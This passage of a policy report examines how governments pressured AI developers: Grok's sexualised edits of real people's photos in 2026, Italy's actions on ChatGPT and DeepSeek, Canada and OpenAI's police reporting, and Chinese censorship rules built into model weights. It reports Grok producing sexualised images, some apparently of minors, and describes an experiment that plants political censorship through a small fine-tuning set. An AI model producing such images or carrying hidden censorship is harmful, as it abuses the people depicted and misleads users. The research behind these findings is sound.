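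A developer that mainly wants to avoid fines has good reason to choose the filter, which it can tighten after each complaint without any retraining. But a filter can only block answers, so a government that wants a chatbot to speak well of the president would need the variant.

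## The Grok image case of January 2026

Turkey blocked some of Grok's posts in July 2025, but no country blocked the chatbot itself until January 2026. By then, Grok was turning photographs of real people into sexualised pictures on request. Three Southeast Asian countries cut off access, and several larger governments opened or threatened proceedings. X responded by changing one part of the product worldwide and another only in some countries.

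### How many images Grok produced

In summer 2025 xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. On X, users could tag Grok's account under a photo and ask for a change, and the account published the result. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to produce nudes but would edit photos to show people in bikinis or underwear. The paper also cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period in late December.

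Later counts measured other things. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 Grok images by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit. More than half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of those people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors. The New York Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model found pictures of women, and the other judged whether they were sexual. The Times article is in the hearing records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Times counted only public posts, so it missed images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

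*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

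Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### From the first complaints to the blocks

On Monday 5 January, Ofcom contacted X and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting UK users. At about the same time, India's technology ministry told X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back. French officials widened an existing investigation of X, and a Brazilian legislator asked the authorities to suspend Grok nationwide. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices demanding stronger safeguards, but X and xAI mainly pointed to their systems for users to report abuse.

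On 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. Fortune (2026) reported that this shut out the vast majority of users. But according to TechSpot (2026), the change only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to the Grok account. They could still edit images elsewhere on X, and nothing changed in the standalone app.

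Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Indonesian officials said Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images made from photos of Indonesian residents, and Malaysia's MCMC said access would stay blocked until the company introduced effective safeguards (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*). The Philippines followed on 16 January, within 24 hours of a government request to its telecommunications regulator.

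These three countries moved much faster than richer ones. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, doubts that religious conservatism explains this, because other religious societies did not do the same. She points out that all three governments had blocked online services before, over matters such as pornography and gambling, so they already had the legal and technical means. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, but it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before reaching a final decision. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January.

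eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) found on 19 January that people in both countries could still use Grok, and cited reports that Indonesia had blocked the app but not the website. It concluded that the bans had little effect on Grok's availability. But it gave no usage figures, and a company may still lose most of its casual users to a block that determined users can get around.

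### What X announced on 14 January

X's statement of 14 January contained three restrictions, each with a different reach:

| What X restricted | For whom | Where | In which product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing | All users | Worldwide | Grok's account on X |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | All users | Only where such images are illegal | Grok's account and the Grok feature within X |
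| Creating or editing any image | Users who do not pay | Worldwide | Grok's account on X |

The restriction on editing existing photographs applied worldwide, while the one on generating new pictures was geo-fenced. Journalists had trouble telling the two apart. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, took the editing restriction to apply only where such images are illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* described it as worldwide. The second reading fits the text better, because the statement mentioned illegality only in connection with generating images, and the version that eWeek quotes says the editing restriction applied to the Grok account "globally".

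X did not list the countries where it considered such images illegal. TechSpot reports that the UK was one and that X attributed the restriction there to a law against creating sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) without consent. That law was not yet in force. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that sharing such images was already a crime, but that creating or requesting them would become one only on 6 February.

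None of the three restrictions covered Grok's own app and website, where, according to the Times, users could still generate sexual images in private.

The Media Leader pointed out another limitation of the geo-block, which is that it depends on where the user is, not on where the person in the picture lives. A paying user in a country without such a law could therefore still generate an image of someone in Britain. A geo-block suits a ban on insulting a president better, because the government mostly cares what its own population reads. A government that wants to stop people anywhere from making sexual images of its residents needs the product to change abroad as well.

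### What happened when journalists tested the restrictions

The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press could still use a free account to edit images through a button on X, in the Grok app and on Grok's website. Kurtenbach reports that a free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis. X's promise was narrow enough that this may not have broken it. The promise mainly covered the Grok account and, for generated images, applied only in places where they were illegal.

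A test by The Verge in the UK was more damaging, since X had said the geo-block applied there. TechSpot reports that The Verge could still use free accounts on X's and Grok's apps and websites to undress real women in photos and put them into sexualised poses. The Guardian got Grok's standalone app to turn photos of fully clothed real women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. Diciu, writing for the radio station LBC, adds that the journalists could then post the clips on X. X's users could therefore still see similar material, even though X had restricted Grok's account on the platform.

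AI Forensics examined Grok again in mid-January. An overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). This cannot be compared directly with the "more than half" in its earlier study, which measured minimal attire.

The restrictions reduced the sexualised images that appeared in public. The Times found that after the announcement the Grok account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In early February, Reuters reporters found that the account no longer produced sexualised pictures in the same volume. The Independent reported that the chatbot still made them, even when the Reuters reporters warned it that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated.

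IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found such images still on the platform in June. This does not necessarily mean Grok was still making them, since some may date from before the restrictions.

### The terms on which three countries restored access

All three Southeast Asian governments had said that they would lift their blocks once Grok had better safeguards. They did so within about three weeks, on different terms:

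| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the company offered | Form of the offer | What officials said about checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Removal of image manipulation features open to abuse, and no pornography | Pledge to the government's cybercrime centre | They had checked the safeguards and were satisfied |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Unspecified security measures | Confirmation after a meeting | They relied on the company's explanations and would monitor it |
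| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | Technical protections, limits on some features, stricter rules, and procedures for responding to incidents | Letter to the minister | They would verify the measures and keep testing them |

The Philippine pledge was the most far-reaching. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) quotes Renato Paraiso, an official at the cybercrime centre, as saying that Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation". Taken literally, that would end all image editing, including harmless uses. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Philippines signals possible lifting of Grok ban after xAI pledges safeguards*, xAI had agreed to tailor Grok for the Philippine market. The technology secretary, Henry Aguda, told the company that it could use the Philippines as a reference in other countries if it protected people there. Daily Tribune's *DICT eyes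 lifting Grok ban with protections* (2026) reports that his talks with xAI covered social media and also the app and website, which X's statement had left out.

The government lifted the block soon after this pledge. The cybercrime centre announced the decision before the meeting at which it and xAI were to finalise the terms. Darang (2026), in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, reports that several agencies carried out a technical assessment, and quotes Paraiso as saying that they had checked the safeguards. But she gives no test results, and she describes the xAI measures that the agencies would keep monitoring as "self-regulation".

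Malaysia revealed less. Its officials met representatives of X on 21 January, and the MCMC lifted the block two days later. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X had "confirmed" the required measures, but Daily Tribune (2026) pointed out that the MCMC did not specify them. The MCMC had also appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings, without saying on what charges.

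Indonesia kept its block longest and obtained a written commitment from X Corp. The ministry's statement, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* lists the measures in the letter, which X said it had already put in place. The ministry promised to test them continuously and to block Grok again if it found further violations. Much of that testing was to happen after Grok reopened, so the ministry gave up the pressure of the block before it could know whether the measures worked over time, though it could easily restore the block.

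### Which government deserves the credit?

Several governments could claim to have changed Grok. The British government did claim this, calling the announcement of 14 January a "vindication". The order of events rules out some of these claims and weakens others.

The first block came on 10 January, a day after the restriction, so the blocks cannot have caused it. Ofcom's deadline was 9 January, so British pressure is a plausible cause. But condemnation was already widespread by then, and Malaysia also wrote to the company that month.

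The statement of 14 January came after the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and any of these may have contributed to it. California announced its investigation only hours before the statement. The European Commission had said before the statement that it had noted "additional measures" by X, so the company was probably already working on them. The Philippine block came two days after the statement and so could not have caused it, though officials in Manila had said they were preparing one.

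The worldwide restriction on editing is the hardest part to credit to any one country. Ofcom had not demanded it, and stressed when it opened its investigation that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see (Ofcom, 2026). The decision model covers only one government at a time. If many governments complain at once, a single worldwide change can satisfy them all, while refusing risks the profit from all those markets. The change also applied to only one kind of request to one account, so it probably cost X little.

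Pressure in the United States makes the effect of foreign markets even harder to isolate. Besides California's investigation, three Democratic senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X's app from their stores. Publishing intimate images of people without their consent had also been a crime under US law since 2025, though "intimate" usually meant nude, and it was unclear whether the law covered pictures of people in bikinis.

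The UK geo-block is easier to attribute because X itself linked it to a British law. Parliament's decision to criminalise creating such images seems to have changed Grok in Britain about three weeks before the relevant offence took effect, even though Britain had not blocked anything. However, The Verge's test suggests that X did not implement the change very well.

For the three countries that did block Grok, the best evidence of the blocks' effect is how the company treated them before and afterwards. Before its block, Malaysia had sent notices and received replies about user reporting. After the block, X sent representatives to a meeting with Malaysian officials and confirmed that it had taken further measures. xAI contacted the Philippine authorities during that country's block, and Indonesia's minister received a letter from the company. The blocks probably won these governments attention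 and formal promises. It is much less clear whether they also led to changes in Grok. X had announced its restrictions before it met the Malaysian officials, and may simply have presented them again. The letter to Indonesia also described steps the company had already taken, so it too may have repeated earlier announcements.

The Philippines has the strongest claim to have won a concession of its own, because xAI's promise to remove image manipulation went well beyond the statement of 14 January. Paraiso said officials were satisfied, but that does not show whether xAI kept the promise. Comparing how Grok responded to the same requests in Manila and in a country that had made no such demand would show this.

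### The investigations since January

In February Ofcom said it did not have the power to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's restrictions had also left out. The Online Safety Act generally covers images made by a chatbot only if they are pornographic, if users can share them with one another on the service, or if the chatbot searches the internet to produce them. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how they used personal data in developing and running Grok, and whether they had suitable safeguards against harmful images.

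Ofcom then tested X and Grok on X directly. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, open pornography that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography without making a finding. The fix changed how X worked, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom is now focusing on whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse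 material. It has not issued a provisional decision and plans another update before the end of 2026. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, but does not describe them.

The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the act mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X should have included it. The Commission could fine X if it agrees, but the US government is pressing it hard to enforce the act less strictly.

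An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing its existing ones in a case where there was little doubt that the worst images were illegal.

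## Changes obtained by one government: Italy and Canada

So many governments complained about Grok at once that it is hard to say which of them caused it to change. The cause is easier to trace in Italy, which acted alone against ChatGPT in March 2023 and received a reply from OpenAI to each of its demands. In Canada, ministers summoned OpenAI after a mass shooting, and the company wrote to them describing what it had already done and what it would do.

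### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began an investigation, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI trained its models on personal data without a legal basis and without telling the people concerned. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it.

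OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and met the Garante by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine demands. On 11 April, the Garante offered to lift the suspension if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The last two, age verification and a media campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

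Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*, reproduces the Garante's list of the changes made by then. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records what OpenAI did afterwards. The main demands had these results:

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI trains on personal data | Published one on its website | Everyone |
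| A way to object to that use | Online form, also open to people who do not use ChatGPT | People in Europe |
| Correction of false personal data, or erasure if correction is impossible | Offered erasure and said it could not yet correct errors | People in Europe |
| An age gate | A button for returning users to confirm their age, and a date of birth at sign-up | Italy, at least for returning users |
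| Age verification | Checks by an outside company, Yoti, from autumn 2023 | Users in Italy |
| A campaign in the Italian media | Newspaper notices and an interview, which the Garante found inadequate | Readers in Italy |

The order required the forms "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered them throughout Europe. This protected it from more than one regulator, because at that time any other national authority could have issued a similar order under the GDPR. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations that spring, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

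The decision model explains the rest of the pattern fairly well. Showing a notice to everyone is no harder than showing it only to Italians. Age verification, which OpenAI confined to Italy, is much more burdensome because each user has to take a selfie, scan an identity document or authorise a small card payment, and some will give up.

Only the demand about false personal data concerned what ChatGPT says. The order allowed OpenAI to erase data where correction was technically impossible, and OpenAI used that option. In November 2023 the company told the Garante that it corrected inaccuracies where it could, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of the answers. ChatGPT might therefore give no description of someone it had previously described wrongly. *At the speed of AI* (2023), a review of the changes by the law firm Lewis Silkin, found that the link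 to the objection form worked, but added that whether anything happened inside the system afterwards was "another matter".

Some of the changes had begun before the suspension. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to keep their conversations out of training by contacting support since ChatGPT's launch, and through an online form since February 2023. For these users, Italy mainly obtained a more visible opt-out form. People who did not use ChatGPT gained more, because OpenAI's privacy policy had not covered how the company used their data. OpenAI also said it had named its legal basis for training in a draft document of February 2023, but the Garante replied that the company should have done so before collecting the data.

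The Garante also accepted less than it had ordered. It had told OpenAI to add an age gate that excluded everyone under 18, but OpenAI's gate admitted anyone over 13 who declared that a parent had agreed.

The media campaign went worse. It was due on 15 May, two weeks after ChatGPT's return, and the Garante was supposed to approve the content. OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica* and bought notices in that newspaper and *La Stampa*. The Garante protested that nobody had consulted it. OpenAI then proposed messages on television and radio, which the Garante said in June fell below its expectations. The Garante still seems to have had some leverage after it let ChatGPT return. It had kept the right to intervene again, and OpenAI did introduce age verification, which was also due after the return.

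### The fine and the one-stop-shop rule

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had failed to inform people properly, check ages, report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, and carry out the earlier campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the fine and the new campaign on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that Ireland had jurisdiction over the case by November 2024, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

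Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that handles personal data across borders answers mainly to one "lead" authority, in the country of its main or only establishment in the European Economic Area. If a company has no establishment there, each of the 30 national authorities can act against it. OpenAI was in that position when Italy suspended ChatGPT. It had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the suspension, but the Irish Data Protection Commission did not recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment until 15 February 2024. Less than three weeks earlier, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had formally notified OpenAI of the proceedings that led to the fine.

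The main question was who handles an investigation that is already under way when a company gains a lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the Irish company existed, because the rule on lead authorities covered only continuing violations. The court disagreed and followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion said that a case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already adopted a final decision. The court reasoned that judges would otherwise have to examine the violations just to determine which authority could investigate them.

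OpenAI said it had been preparing the Irish subsidiary before the data breach, and the court made no finding about its motives. Whatever its motives, a developer can greatly reduce one member state's leverage by opening an office in another. The first state can still object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and Article 66 of the GDPR lets it take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. It may therefore still be able to impose a temporary suspension like the one in 2023, but it would find it much harder to follow that with a final penalty.

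Ireland obtained two changes for the whole EU, though both concerned training data rather than the answers models should give. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and filters on the output. In August 2024, the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

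Critics doubt that Ireland uses this power enough. The privacy group noyb says the commission has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies, though appeals were holding up billions of euros. As of March 2026, the Garante was the only European authority that had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

The one-stop-shop rule does not protect DeepSeek, whose Italian ban of January 2025 was still in force in March 2026. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had been late to appoint a representative in the EU (Radiocor's *AI*). Companies with an Irish base can also face Italian fines. The Garante announced an €805 million fine against Meta in November 2026 (Garante Privacy's *Facebook*). The rule covers only the GDPR, and Italy's competition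 authority, which ordered Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, enforces other laws, including consumer protection law.

### Italian warnings about false answers

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, used consumer law against three chatbot companies over hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. The companies were DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), published on 30 April, reports that all three cases ended in binding commitments, with no finding that any company had broken the law.

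All three companies agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, and to warn customers before they register or pay. Nova AI also promised to explain that it passes on other chatbots' answers without combining or processing them. These commitments change the product, not the model, and anyone in Italy can check that the warnings are there.

A report on the law blog GALA describes DeepSeek's commitments in more detail. Before the investigation, DeepSeek told users only that they were talking to an AI whose answers were "for reference only", and this notice was not in Italian. It agreed to add the banner within 90 days, translate its terms of use and show a further warning in conversations about legal, medical or financial matters. The further warning takes slightly more engineering than a permanent banner because DeepSeek has to recognise the subject of a conversation.

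DeepSeek also committed to reducing hallucinations. It would filter its pretraining data carefully, use specialised questions and answers and reinforcement learning in post-training, and let the chatbot consult reputable sources. This is the only commitment in the three cases that concerns the model itself. DeepSeek is unlikely to train a separate model for Italy, so any improvement would probably reach its users everywhere, including people who download the weights.

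Italy may have gained little from this promise. DeepSeek had already told the authority in its defence that it was continually improving its training data and using outside sources to check answers. It also maintained that no known method can eliminate hallucinations, and the authority accepted this. GALA's account of the commitments mentions no target for the error rate, no agreed test and no baseline for later results.

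Testers could measure the chatbot's error rate by asking it the same questions, with known answers, before and after the changes. Suppose it got 24 of 200 questions wrong before and 18 after (these figures are invented). That fall of a quarter could easily be due to chance. A larger test would solve that problem, but the result would still depend on which questions the testers chose and whether they turned on web search. A chatbot can also reduce its false answers by declining more questions. Even a clear improvement might have come without Italy's intervention, because every developer is trying to make its models more accurate. Without an agreed test, DeepSeek could keep its promise by doing the work it describes, even if its answers did not improve.

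DeepSeek made these commitments while the Garante's ban on it was still in force. In January 2025 it had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, yet by December it was promising Italy's competition authority that it would put up banners in Italian. DeepSeek may have responded differently because the two authorities asked for different things. The Garante objected to how the company handled personal data, which is expensive to change, while the competition authority was largely satisfied with warnings.

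### Canada and OpenAI's reports to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, and then herself, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later disclosed that it had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated system had flagged conversations about gun violence, and staff had reviewed them. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026). The company decided the messages did not show the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required. No Canadian law obliged it to report them.

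Four federal ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. Afterwards, they said they were "disappointed" and expected concrete action within days. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would let the company report on its plans before the ministers turned to legislation (Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026)). Solomon said that "all options are on the table", but the ministers specifically threatened new legislation.

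Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy replied to Solomon by letter, describing changes the company had already made and promising others (O'Leary, 2026). Solomon announced a further measure after a video call with Altman on 4 March.

| Change | When it came | Where it seems to apply | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser criteria for reporting users to the police | "Several months" before the letter | All countries | Company procedure |
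| Direct contact points with Canadian police | Promised in the letter at the ministers' request | Canada | Company procedure |
| Local helplines for users in distress, where ChatGPT knows their location | Existing practice, which the letter promised to expand | All countries | What the chatbot says |
| Better detection of banned users who open new accounts | Existing system, which the letter promised to improve | All countries | Account monitoring |
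| Review of old cases under the new criteria | Announced by Solomon after the call | Canada | Company procedure |

The most important change came before the ministers' pressure. Under the old criteria, a user's conversations had to show credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since stopped expecting users to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Global News asked the company several times when it had changed the criteria, but got no answer. "Several months ago" would put the change before the shooting, in which case neither the shooting nor the ministers can have caused it. The ministers got a public description of the change and a promise to keep refining the criteria with Canadian experts.

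The police contact points are the only new measure that the letter attributes to the ministers' request. OpenAI promised to catch returning users because it found, after the shooting, that the killer had opened a second account. The public outcry and the Wall Street Journal's report on the case might have led OpenAI to make the same promise without any threat of legislation.

It is less certain that OpenAI agreed to review old cases. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to check previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the call but not this commitment. BetaKit also noted that most of what Altman agreed to closely resembled OpenAI's letter from the week before. Solomon said OpenAI would also submit a report on how it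 identifies dangerous users, and that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine it. In late May, Giansante wrote that OpenAI had not yet provided its plan for meeting the goals in its letter.

The government went ahead with legislation anyway, introducing Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). It would also create a Digital Safety Commission. One advocate thinks the bill's effect will depend on the details, and a computer scientist wants it to address chatbots' tendency to flatter users (Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026)). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell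 short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

David Eby, the province's premier, had called for a national minimum standard for reporting users to the police, arguing that companies could not be trusted to set their own. The law professor Michael Geist told BetaKit that a lower, compulsory threshold could harm privacy. He said people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw little difference with chatbots. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because an email service is not designed to be agreeable and persuasive. If OpenAI uses its looser reporting criteria everywhere, they also affect the privacy of users in countries that did not ask for them.

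British Columbia had less success getting information. When the province announced in September that it had sued OpenAI in California, Sharma said the company had refused to hand over the killer's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Days later she said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company challenged that order in October (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). OpenAI had no office in Canada at the time of the February meeting, and Canada's federal privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies are harder to investigate when they have no office in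 the country.

### What came easily and what did not

Italy and Canada quickly obtained things that a company can add around a model, such as notices, forms, banners and a contact for the police. OpenAI met the Garante's first seven demands in 17 days and wrote to the Canadian ministers within two days. Each addition gives the government something to show the public. The additions are also easy to make, so under the decision model even a modest threat is enough to obtain them.

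The companies resisted demands that would have given a government control or information. OpenAI ran its own publicity in Italy without the Garante's approval, would not say when it had changed its reporting criteria, and withheld the killer's conversations from British Columbia. It had reasons besides cost, since handing over conversations raises privacy problems and documents can be used against it in court. Withholding the conversations also made it harder for Canada to demand better answers from ChatGPT, because the government did not know what the chatbot had said to the killer.

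Italy and Canada put little pressure on developers to change their models' answers. Canada asked mainly about the police and help for people in distress. Italy asked OpenAI to correct false statements about people, but its order allowed erasure instead. It also asked DeepSeek to reduce hallucinations but set no numerical target. Neither company had to choose between retraining a model and losing the Italian market.

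## Chinese content rules and models used abroad

China asks for many changes to what a model says, while Italy and Canada asked for few. Since 15 August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have listed political content that AI services must not produce. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so people around the world run models built under these rules.

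### What the rules require

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main provisions of China's generative AI rules. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The CAC can fine companies that do not comply or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

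Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* (a China Media Project report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency) that a company must file its rules for vetting training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model give an incomplete answer. CAC staff reportedly also run extensive tests. Nobody outside the process knows the exact criteria, but a standards committee under the CAC has published sample test questions. One question, about using social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, is given as an example of a threat to national unity.

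### Restrictions on the server and in the weights

A developer can meet these rules by running software on its own servers or by changing the model's weights. The CAC's enforcement campaign of April to July 2025 led to both kinds of change. According to the CAC's own account, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, while companies such as 360 improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content.

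The choice decides which foreign users the restriction affects:

| How someone abroad uses the model | Filter on the developer's server | Restriction in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own app or API | Applies, unless the developer exempts foreign users | Applies |
| By running a downloaded copy | Does not apply | Applies |
| Through a product that another company built on a copy | Does not apply | Applies, unless that company trained it away |

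People in the bottom row may not know they are using a Chinese model, because the licences generally do not require a company to say which model it built on. Colville and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025.

### DeepSeek R1 on a private computer

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided political questions about China even when people ran it without DeepSeek's servers. This is the best evidence of a restriction in the model's weights.

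To find such questions, they took 96 topics from a collection of articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then removed every question that any of three American models treated as unsafe, so that ordinary safety rules could not explain a refusal, and kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 questions in English. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the rest. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces before an answer.

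Naseh and colleagues selected those 10,030 questions for being censored, so they cannot show how often R1 censors. A separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 topics, gives a better measure. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was for the Great Leap Forward, where it censored two-thirds of the questions. R1 censored less in some other languages. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 questions, it censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

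Another experiment suggests that such a restriction is easy to add. Naseh and colleagues put 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples and used it to fine-tune a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its scores in mathematics and science. It also began to censor other Chinese political topics not covered in the examples. In the decision model, D, the cost of a separate version, can therefore be low even when the change is in the weights, although the developer still has to test and run the second version.

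### The same request about China and about other countries

A model that refuses many political questions may simply be cautious. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 political requests in which only the place names and the name of the government changed. A user might ask for help with a lawful petition in two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy or two invented towns. They sent the requests in English to ten models and recorded how often each group refused:

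| Models | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution cannot explain the gap of about 62 percentage points in the first row, because the requests were otherwise identical. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a plan for a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

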